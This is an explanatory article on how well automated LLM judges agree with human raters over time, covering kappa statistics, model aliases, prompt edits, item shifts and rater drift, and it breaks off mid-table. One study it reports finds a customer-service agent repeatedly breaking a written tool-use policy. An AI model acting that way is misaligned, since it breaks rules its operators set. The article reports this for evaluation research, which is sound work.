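# Monitoring how closely automated judges agree with human raters as the judging models change

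## Automated judges, human labels and measures of agreement

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems using a fixed prompt and rubric. The rubric is a written description of what counts as a good or acceptable answer. The research literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers adopted it because chat assistants and similar systems produce open-ended text that has no answer key, and because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge is useful only to the extent that its verdicts match people's, so its users compare a sample of its verdicts with human reference labels, which are the verdicts or scores that human raters gave the same items. The judge's agreement is how closely the two match, as measured by a stated statistic.

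A comparison between an automated judge and human raters describes the judge as it was when tested. The company that hosts the underlying model may later update it, or the team that runs the judge may reword the prompt or move to a newer model. Agreement with people can then rise or fall, often with no outward sign. Monitoring agreement over time requires knowing what a judge consists of, what the common statistics measure, and how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

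### Forms and uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three designs for automated judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score, for example out of ten. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. Safety evaluations often use a simpler design, in which the judge passes or fails a response against a rubric. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge decides whether a response is an example of the violation described in the rubric.

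Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed. For example, if a new model marks every answer down by one point, every score falls, but the better of two answers still ranks higher.

Automated judges are now used far beyond the chat benchmarks for which researchers first tried them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines judges that score student essays, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews their use on medical text, including to rate the adequacy and safety of answers about lung cancer care.

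### Judge versions, aliases and pinned snapshots

A judge version is one combination of model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training), serving software, settings, prompt and rubric. Changing any of these makes a new version, even when the model keeps its name. Changing the prompt can affect judgments substantially even when the weights stay the same. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions in both answer orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under their default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that the model had produced beforehand. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, also compares different models using the same prompt.

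Researchers who compare versions therefore have to record exactly what they ran. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats replacing a judge as changing the measuring instrument. It identifies judges with downloadable weights by revision hash, which is a fingerprint of the exact files, and commercial judges by a dated snapshot or a service-tier identifier.

Most users of a hosted model see only its name, which may be a pinned snapshot, referring to one fixed release, or an alias, whose underlying model the provider may change. Google moves its "latest" aliases, such as gemini-flash-latest, to each new release of the model and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four successive snapshots behind the alias chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026, and recommends a named model for production use instead. A judge that calls such an alias may therefore change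 version several times in one summer.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation.

Pinning a model also leaves parts of the system free to change. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each identifier but warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. In March it corrected a fault in the image encoder of GPT-5.4 and kept the same model name. By the definition above, the first change created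 a new version of every judge that runs on GPT-5.2, and the second created a new version of every judge that uses GPT-5.4 to grade images. OpenAI's entries on these changes give no evidence that verdicts on text changed.

Even an unchanged version does not always return the same verdict. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* warns that models sometimes give different outputs for the same input. Norman and colleagues measured this by running judges repeatedly on the same items at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. On one benchmark, the judges' test-retest reliability coefficients ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run.

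Teams nevertheless tend to validate a judge only once, because human labelling is expensive. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect research-integrity norms, is typical in its proportions: two judges both returned valid verdicts in 20,548 cases, while three people labelled 997 responses. The human sample is used to establish that the judge is good enough, and the judge then assesses the remaining responses alone. This is sensible while the judge version stays the same and new items resemble those in the sample, but it provides no way to detect when either condition stops holding.

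### The claim that judges match people

The belief that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes between pairs of answers. The paper defines agreement between two types of rater as the probability that a randomly chosen rater of each type gives the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between humans.

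Measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are treated. GPT-4's agreement with human raters fell from 85% to 66%, and agreement between humans fell to 63%, when ties were included and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie whenever it changed after the two answers swapped places. (Random verdicts would reach 50% without ties and 33% with them.) GPT-4 kept its small lead over a second human under both methods. Its agreement with human raters also rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the overall figure depends on how many easy comparisons the sample contains. These results cover one 2023 model judging the chat assistants of that year, so agreement for a judge built on another model needs to be measured separately.

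### What the statistics measure

Suppose a team keeps an anchor set, which *Who Drifted* (2026) defines as a fixed, held-out collection of items with frozen human labels, drawn before monitoring starts. Humans passed 100 of its 200 items and failed the other 100. The team's current judge, version A, wrongly fails 15 items and wrongly passes 15.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
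| Humans passed | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Humans failed | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Percent agreement, P, is the share of items on which judge and humans give the same verdict:

P = matching verdicts / all items = (85 + 85) / 200 = 0.85

This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. A judge that passed every item without reading it would score 0.50 on this set, and 0.90 on a set where humans passed 90% of items.

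Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that. Let C be the agreement that one would expect if judge and humans each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the items. With a judge's pass rate of a and a human pass rate of b,

C = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

With more than two categories, C is the sum, over all categories, of the judge's share times the human share. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Version A and the humans each pass 100 of 200 items, or 50%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

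Kappa has limitations too. It does not distinguish a judge that is too strict from one that is too lenient, and it depends on the mix of labels in the sample. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of this dependence in RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is the preferred one. The standard loading software puts the preferred response first in every pair, so the human label is always "first". In the formula, b is then 1 and both C and P equal a, so kappa is zero for any judge, however accurate. They had to shuffle the positions to get a meaningful kappa.

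Graded scores call for other measures, because a judge that gives 4 where a human gave 5 is less wrong than one that gives 1. Write j for the judge's score on an item and h for the human score. The simplest measure is the mean judge-minus-human gap:

g = mean of (j − h)

This is the judge's severity, that is, how far its average score lies below or above the human average on the same items. A negative g marks a harsh judge. The gap ignores errors that cancel: if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, version A has a gap of zero although it gets 30 items wrong. Correlation has the opposite weakness. It is

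r = covariance of j and h / (standard deviation of j × standard deviation of h)

and it records how far judge and humans rise and fall together, with no regard to whether the judge scores everything too low or uses a narrower range of marks.

Quadratically weighted kappa, common in essay scoring, combines these aspects. It compares the squared differences that occur with those that would occur if one paired judge scores and human scores at random:

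weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference on the same item) / (mean squared difference over all possible pairings)

A little algebra turns this into

weighted κ = 2 × covariance / (variance of j + variance of h + g²)

The second form shows that the statistic falls when the judge and humans order the items differently, when their scores have different spreads, and when the judge becomes harsher or more lenient. We can't tell from the statistic alone which of these has happened. Suppose humans give four essays the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 2, 5 and 4.

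| Statistic | First judge (one point low) | Second judge (swaps neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean gap | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding one point to each of the first judge's scores corrects them completely. No such correction helps the second judge, whose scores have the right average but the wrong order. It has lost resolution, the degree to which a judge's scores separate better items from worse ones. Percent agreement rates the two judges as equally useless, and weighted kappa places them fairly close together. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore warns that a monitor based on weighted kappa reports neither the direction nor the size of a shift.

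Published validations show how much the choice of statistic can affect a judge's apparent reliability. *DART* (2026), a method for training models to avoid harmful answers, checked its judge against two annotators on 200 samples. On the yes-or-no question of whether a response had become more harmful, the judge reached 82.5% accuracy and a kappa of 0.66. When rating how serious the harm was, it matched exactly in 68.6% of cases and came within one level in 92.2%, but its weighted kappa was only 0.59. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) assessed 54 judges, first by correlation with human scores and then by Cohen's kappa. The correlation was at least 0.80 for 36 judges, but only 27 reached the paper's top tier after the kappa analysis.

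Pooling across criteria hides as much variation in agreement as pooling across kinds of error. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) evaluates chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It reports a kappa of 0.74 between the majority vote of three judges and the human consensus. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellishes, to 0.97, for whether it fails to refer the user to help.

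### Consistent judges can still be biased

The preprint by Norman and colleagues is the broadest recent check on the 2023 claim. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. In separate parts of the study, they measured agreement with human labels, repeated each item three to five times to measure consistency, and presented every pair in both orders to measure bias.

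On MT-Bench, raw agreement without ties was between 0.79 and 0.85 for all 21 judges, much as in 2023, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. The paper attributes the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement, but by its own formula chance explains only part of the gap. Raw agreement of 0.85 with chance agreement of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48. The two statistics probably cover different items, since the raw figure excludes human ties and kappa apparently includes them. By the same formula, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.65, close to the 66% found in 2023 with ties included. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, chance does account for the gap. GPT-5.4 has raw agreement of 0.940 and a kappa of 0.879, and the formula gives 0.88. The paper's advice to report kappa beside raw agreement still holds, provided that both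 are calculated on the same items.

Their comparison across benchmarks is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where labels express preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they express correctness. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. A team that monitored its judge only on MT-Bench would have seen almost no change in agreement across these three models. The contrast between studies is even sharper for Mixtral 8x22B, which ranks first in *Judge's Verdict* with a kappa of 0.81 and last on JudgeBench with 0.27. Agreement therefore depends on the kind of item being judged as well as on the model.

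The most relevant result for monitoring is that a judge can be highly repeatable and still biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias, 0.192. Position bias here is the distance between 0.5 and the first position's share of wins when every pair appears in both orders. One of the two positions therefore won about 69% of the time, where a neutral judge would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash combined a reliability of 0.988 with a bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, even though its choices would not depend on what the answers said. Repeated runs on the same items can therefore establish that a judge is stable, but a stable judge may still make the same errors each time.

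Based on this, Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge before deployment. It includes a chance-corrected statistic, tests with both answer orders, at least three repeated runs, and at least two benchmarks of different kinds. A judge with reliability above 0.95 should also have a position bias below 0.10 before its users call it reliable. Their figures are limited to English text and one prompt template, with the models' reasoning mode switched off or restricted where possible. The figures also describe hosted models during five weeks of 2026, and the researchers did not check later whether models with the same names still gave the same results.

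### The human ceiling

All of these statistics take the human labels as the standard, yet human raters disagree among themselves. Their disagreement limits how much agreement one can expect from a judge, and careful validations report human-human agreement alongside judge-human agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge matched individual annotators in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and annotators matched each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). In *SciIntBench*, pairs of humans had kappas between 0.85 and 0.89, while kappa with the human consensus was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. By this measure, all three judges agree with human raters about as well as another person does.

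A judge can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did in 2023, so the human figure is not a strict "ceiling". Suppose that each human gives the consensus verdict on a two-way choice with probability q, independently of the others. Two humans then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If that equals 0.81, q is about 0.89, and a judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with a single human 89% of the time. The human-to-human figure is therefore a benchmark for an ordinary rater, and the true limit for a judge is somewhat higher. A judge above the benchmark may simply give the consensus verdict more often than individual humans do. *Judge's Verdict* labels four such judges "super-consistent"; the human average there was 0.80.

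High agreement between judges can't replace comparison with human labels. The two judges in *SciIntBench* agreed with each other in 96.3% of cases but with the human consensus in only about 91%, so they must share some errors.

Human labels can also be unreliable, even when the set of labels is fixed. Zheng and colleagues showed labellers GPT-4's reasoning whenever the two had disagreed. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes work by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, who used simulations based on five real datasets to study how many raters an item needs. They concluded that the usual one to five are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and that capturing the range of opinion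 generally takes more than ten. A majority vote gives an item the same label whether the raters all agreed or split three to two. A judge that disagrees with the label makes a much smaller error when the raters were split, if it makes one at all.

For this reason, no single value of kappa defines a good judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found a median of 0.78 over ten medical studies, but the level of human disagreement differs between those tasks. Version A's 0.70 would be just below the level of human agreement in *DART*, where two annotators reached 0.72, and well below it in *SciIntBench*.

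## Four causes of a change in measured agreement

Suppose a team measures a kappa of 0.70 for version A in March and 0.46 in September. A worse judge is only one possible explanation, because agreement depends on four things: the judge's model and the software that serves it, the judge's prompt and rubric, the items, and the standard that the human raters apply. A change in any of them can change kappa, and several may change in the same six months. The team can't identify the cause from kappa alone, so it has to vary one of the four while holding the other three fixed.

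In the narrow sense, judge drift is a change over time in how the judge scores the same items, so only changes to the judge itself count. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more widely, applying it to a fixed judge that loses agreement because the stream of cases has changed. The narrow sense is more useful for diagnosis, because going back to the previous judge version can undo a change in the judge but does nothing about new items or stricter raters.

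Some changes in measured agreement are only noise. With 200 items, sampling error gives version A's kappa a standard error of about 0.05. Judges also give different verdicts on the same item when they are run again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two pinned Claude Sonnet snapshots had per-item flip rates of 5.16% and 3.57% between repeated runs on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. A team needs to know its own judge's flip rate before it looks for a cause of the change.

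### The model or the serving software

This cause covers any change in how the system turns the same prompt into a verdict, such as new weights, a different default for reasoning effort or a reworked inference program. For example, a team's judge calls a model through an alias, and the provider moves the alias to a new release that is stricter about unsupported claims. The judge now fails answers that the raters pass, even though the team changed nothing.

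To isolate this cause, the team sends the same items with the same prompt to the old and new models and compares both sets of verdicts with the same human labels. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can use that model's stored verdicts instead, provided the team also kept the exact prompt and settings.

Pinning a snapshot does not rule this cause out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares one pinned checkpoint in June and August, using the same request template. At the "low" reasoning setting, the model used its thinking mode on 59% of runs in June and on none in August. One component of the bias under study halved while a related component stayed exactly the same, so a single summary statistic could have hidden the change. The model was answering moral questions, not grading outputs, but a judge that relied on the same setting would have lost its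 reasoning step while its model name stayed the same. Customers have no parameter that fixes the serving layer, so the paper recommends recording collection dates and behavioural reference points as well as model identifiers.

### The prompt or rubric

Measured agreement can change when someone edits the judge's instructions, even if the model's weights stay the same. The edit may change the wording, the order of the criteria, the examples or the scale. For example, a colleague adds "the answer must name a source" to the rubric to catch a fault that users reported. The judge then starts to fail unsourced answers to simple questions, which the raters still pass. The team can isolate the effect by running the old and new prompts on the same model and items, then comparing both sets of verdicts with the same rater labels.

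*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Zhu, gives an extreme example. Zhu had language models write outputs in a required three-section format, then had models from other providers score them out of ten. Saving the outputs allowed Zhu to change only the judge's prompt. In one part of the data, ChatGPT judged eight Gemini outputs under three versions of that prompt. Under version 0, all eight failed the format requirement and the mean score was 0. Under versions 1 and 2, none failed, and the mean scores were 8 and 10, respectively.

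Eight outputs from one combination of models can't show how often prompt edits have effects this large. The figures are also scores rather than rates of agreement with human labels, so they don't show which prompt graded correctly. They do show how much a prompt edit could change agreement. If human raters had failed all eight outputs on format, the edit from version 0 to version 1 would have reduced agreement on that criterion from 100% to zero. Agreement would have risen from zero to 100% if the raters had passed all eight.

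The same study shows why saved outputs matter. Zhu kept the judge prompt at its baseline but made the format instructions to the writing models implicit instead of explicit. Format failures rose from 8 of 48 outputs to 34 of 48, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. The outputs had changed, but on a dashboard the fall would look much like the effect of a stricter judge. Zhu advises teams to pin the judge prompt as well as the model, and never to pool scores from different judge versions.

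Teams often change the model and the prompt together, because a new model seems to need new instructions. To separate the two effects, they need to test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used a similar crossed design for models that review scientific papers. Changes to the instructions or the client software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between model versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The size of the model effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a paraphrase of the same rubric restored part of the spread of scores that a newer judge had lost.

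### The judged items

The items change when the judge receives different questions, serves different users or grades a new version of the product. Agreement can then change even though the judge and the raters' standard have stayed the same.

Sometimes only the mix of good and bad outputs has changed. Version A gives the right verdict on 85% of the items humans pass and 85% of those they fail. Suppose the product improves, so that humans pass 90% of its outputs instead of 50%. Raw agreement stays at 0.85, but the judge's pass rate becomes 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, chance agreement rises from 0.50 to about 0.72, and kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.46. This change in mix accounts for the whole drop in the opening example, even though the judge is as accurate as before on both good and bad outputs.

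In other cases the judge makes more mistakes on the new items. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that all the judges they tested lost some performance on questions that they had not seen in training. For product upgrades, the most detailed evidence comes from Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a single-author preprint from September. Li asked whether a fixed judge makes the same errors on a new version of an agent as on the old one. (An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps.)

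The main dataset comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real software issues and the project's own tests decide whether they succeeded. Li took 35 public submissions that all used one simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, 12 of them plain model upgrades. For each of 250 issues, three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) read the issue and the agent's proposed code change, or patch, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 was to be a fourth judge, but an outage cut its run short. The reference labels are test results, so the study measures agreement with tests rather than with human verdicts, the standard that matters elsewhere for automated judges.

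A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let s be an agent's true success rate, t the share of its successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of its failures that the judge accepts. The success rate according to the judge is

judged rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

and the difference between a new and an old version works out as

judged difference = (t_old − f_old) × true difference + (t_new − t_old) × s_new + (f_new − f_old) × (1 − s_new)

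If t and f are the same for both versions, only the first term remains. The measured difference is then smaller than the true difference but has the same direction, as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures. The other two terms are the differential error, which can create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

Suppose that both versions succeed on 60% of tasks and that the judge accepts 90% of each version's successes. It accepts 40% of the old version's failures but 60% of the new version's. The judged success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.78, an apparent improvement of eight points, while the judge's raw agreement with the true outcomes falls from 0.78 to 0.70.

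Li found this kind of error in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, after correcting for the number of tests. In simulations of a judge whose errors did not depend on the version, only about 1% of combinations met the same criterion. Depending on the judge, the median agent had between 40% and 66% of its failed patches accepted. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the less successful half.

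The effect on decisions was smaller. The judges ranked the 35 agents in broadly the right order. In eight of the 60 combinations, a judge's results showed a statistically clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, but six of those eight upgrades also scored slightly better on the tests. One change of program and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, while two judges' results showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

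The natural explanation is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. A weak agent may edit the wrong file, while a strong one may fix the reported symptom but miss a case that only the tests cover. A judge that reads the patch without running it will catch the first mistake more easily than the second. Li had less success confirming a mechanism than measuring the effect. If near misses fooled judges, they might accept failures more often on tasks that other agents had solved. They did so on web-browsing tasks, but the relationship was strongly reversed on the coding issues. The agents' own reports did not appear to mislead the judges either. In a randomised test, adding the agent's closing message to the patch changed the acceptance of failures by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and all three intervals included zero.

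A cause is easier to see in the paper's second dataset, τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests and success is determined by the final state of a database. On 108 retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude. The written policy for these agents forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations. The judge was therefore, at least in part, applying a stricter standard than the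 database check, and its error rate differed between the agents because one broke the rule more often. A company that cares about the policy might reasonably prefer the judge's standard.

The link between capability and false acceptance also appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues. Faulty tests could produce the same link if they wrongly failed more patches from strong agents. When Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample, it disputed 23% of the test failures among patches that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. The judges' verdicts also varied between runs, with between 86% and 91% matching the originals when Li later resubmitted 100 patches. Li kept the study plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify that it preceded the results. There is less evidence from comparisons with human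 labels. On 1,106 web-agent runs labelled by experts, all 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but four agents are too few to show a significant trend.

Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version can increase the error. In the example above, the true success rate is 0.60, but the standard correction gives (0.78 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.76, which doubles the error from 8 points to 16. In Li's coding data, the correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

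To isolate a change in the items, the team has one judge version score old and new outputs in the same period, and has raters label both sets under the same instructions. It then compares t and f between the sets. Equal rates with a different kappa suggest that the mix changed, while different rates mean that the judge scores the new outputs more or less accurately than the old ones. Having both product versions attempt the same tasks, as Li did, also keeps task difficulty constant. Re-scoring an anchor set can't reveal a change in the items, because its outputs never change.

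### The human standard

Human raters can change their minds about what counts as acceptable, or a team can replace them with people who have different views. Suppose raters label version A's 200 items again a year later and now fail 20 of the 100 they originally passed. The judge had passed 17 of those 20. Its stored verdicts have not changed, but raw agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.78 and kappa from 0.70 to 0.56.

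Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed such changes within a single sitting. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes grading criteria, generates automatic graders and asks the user to mark sample outputs as good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them required that the entities extracted from a text be proper nouns, and at first failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

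A study of nine people working on one task can't show how common criteria drift is, and raters' criteria might settle with longer experience. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would, because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them. If they are right, a product upgrade can change the items, the human standard and the judge's prompt within one release, because new outputs lead raters to revise their criteria and the team then edits the judge's rubric to match.

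*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence on a far larger scale, using data from Chatbot Arena. On this public website, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The researchers kept only votes between models with fixed versions (dated snapshots and models with published weights), which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

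For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes for one answer or the other, however, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, when votes were few, and showed no trend in 2024.

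Visitors wrote their own prompts, so harder questions could also explain the rise. Controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of prompts reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy, single-turn English prompts it was 1.30. To check for changes in how providers served the models, the researchers looked at models whose answers stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points. The rise also continued during periods when the website's interface did not change. But the data contain no prompt text, so nobody could compare votes on identical questions, and the case for a change in the voters depends on ruling out other explanations one at a time.

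A change in who votes does not explain the result either. Among voters active for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, though the data identify voters by network address, which may not always correspond to one person. Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a model against everything they have seen from the field, so an unchanged model seems to get worse as others improve. They can't tell whether voters raised their threshold or noticed more flaws, and their data end in August 2024.

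This study included no automated judges, but its results apply fairly directly to monitoring them. A judge that applies the 2023 pass-or-fail standard will look too lenient compared with 2024 labels, even if neither the judge nor the products have changed. Pairwise judges should be less affected, because voters' choices between two answers were stable in 2024.

The shift was also largely common to all models, so it can be corrected for. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not involve a given model and subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They add that some of the change may belong in the figures, because if users really do need more from a model, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. They therefore recommend reporting results against both a fixed standard and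 a current one.

A team can isolate a change in the human standard by mixing old items into the current labelling queue, with the old labels hidden, and comparing the judge's stored verdicts with both the old and new labels. Reusing stored verdicts keeps changes to the judge's model or prompt from affecting the result. Raters never reproduce their own labels perfectly, so the team should look for a shift in one direction, such as more items marked as failing, rather than for any difference. Keeping some of the original raters helps distinguish a change in the standard from a change in who is rating.

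### The isolating comparisons

| Cause | What varies | What stays fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or serving software | Old and new model, or one model at two dates | Prompt and rubric, items, human labels | Agreement of each set of verdicts with the same labels |
| Prompt or rubric | Old and new instructions | Model and serving period, items, human labels | Agreement of each set of verdicts with the same labels |
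| Judged items | Old and new outputs, ideally for the same tasks | Judge version, raters and their instructions | Share of human-passed and of human-failed items that the judge accepts, in each set |
| Human standard | Old and fresh labels for the same items | Items and the judge's stored verdicts | Agreement of the stored verdicts with each set of labels |

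## What changes when a judge is replaced by a newer version

Studies from the second half of 2026 give little support to the common expectation that a newer judge model will be stricter or more accurate than the one it replaces. They also show that a single number, such as the change in the average score or in kappa, can obscure what has changed, although teams that have both versions score the same items tend to summarise the difference this way.

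### Severity, ranking and resolution

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a preprint from October 2026, Zhang and Yang distinguish three changes that a new version can bring: a shift in severity, a new ranking of the items and a loss of resolution. The distinction comes from a simple model of how a judge turns an item into a score:

score = g(w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of the item on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight the judge gives that criterion. The constant b is the same for every item, and g is an increasing function that converts the total into a mark on the scale. Changing b makes the judge harsher or more lenient, changing the relative weights can reorder the items, and flattening g brings the scores closer together.

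Suppose the old judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3. The table shows its scores for three papers, followed by those from three possible replacements.

| Paper | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | One point harsher | Weights swapped | Flattened scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
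| Average | | | 3.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

The harsher judge's average score changes the most, but adding one point to each of its scores restores the old ones exactly. Swapping the weights reverses the order of the papers without changing the average. The flattened judge's scores contain none of the information in the old ones, so no adjustment can recover it.

Zhang and Yang prove that, if the items are varied enough, a single increasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists only when the weights keep the same proportions. If the proportions change, some pairs of items swap order. The conversion uses only the old score, which isn't enough to identify those pairs.

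This model of how judges score is idealised because it assumes that both versions assess each criterion in the same way and differ only in how they combine the assessments. Nobody can observe how much weight a language model gives to soundness or novelty, so the data show which kind of change occurred but not which criterion caused it.

### Three open-weight upgrades and two commercial ones

To see which changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of models with downloadable weights: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They used fixed model files so that a provider could not change the models unnoticed. The models judged 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had scored soundness and identified defects. An anchor set contained 48 of these proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary),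 and the other 300 formed a wider pool.

The researchers preregistered the work in six stages, fixing the prompts and analysis code before judging began in each stage, and logged 17 later amendments. The study used 14,882 judge calls, including those for two commercial pairs.

The next table gives severity shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of items they order the same way and the pairs they reverse. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

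| Upgrade | Severity, anchor set | Severity, wider pool | Separation | Tau between versions | Tau between runs of one version (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
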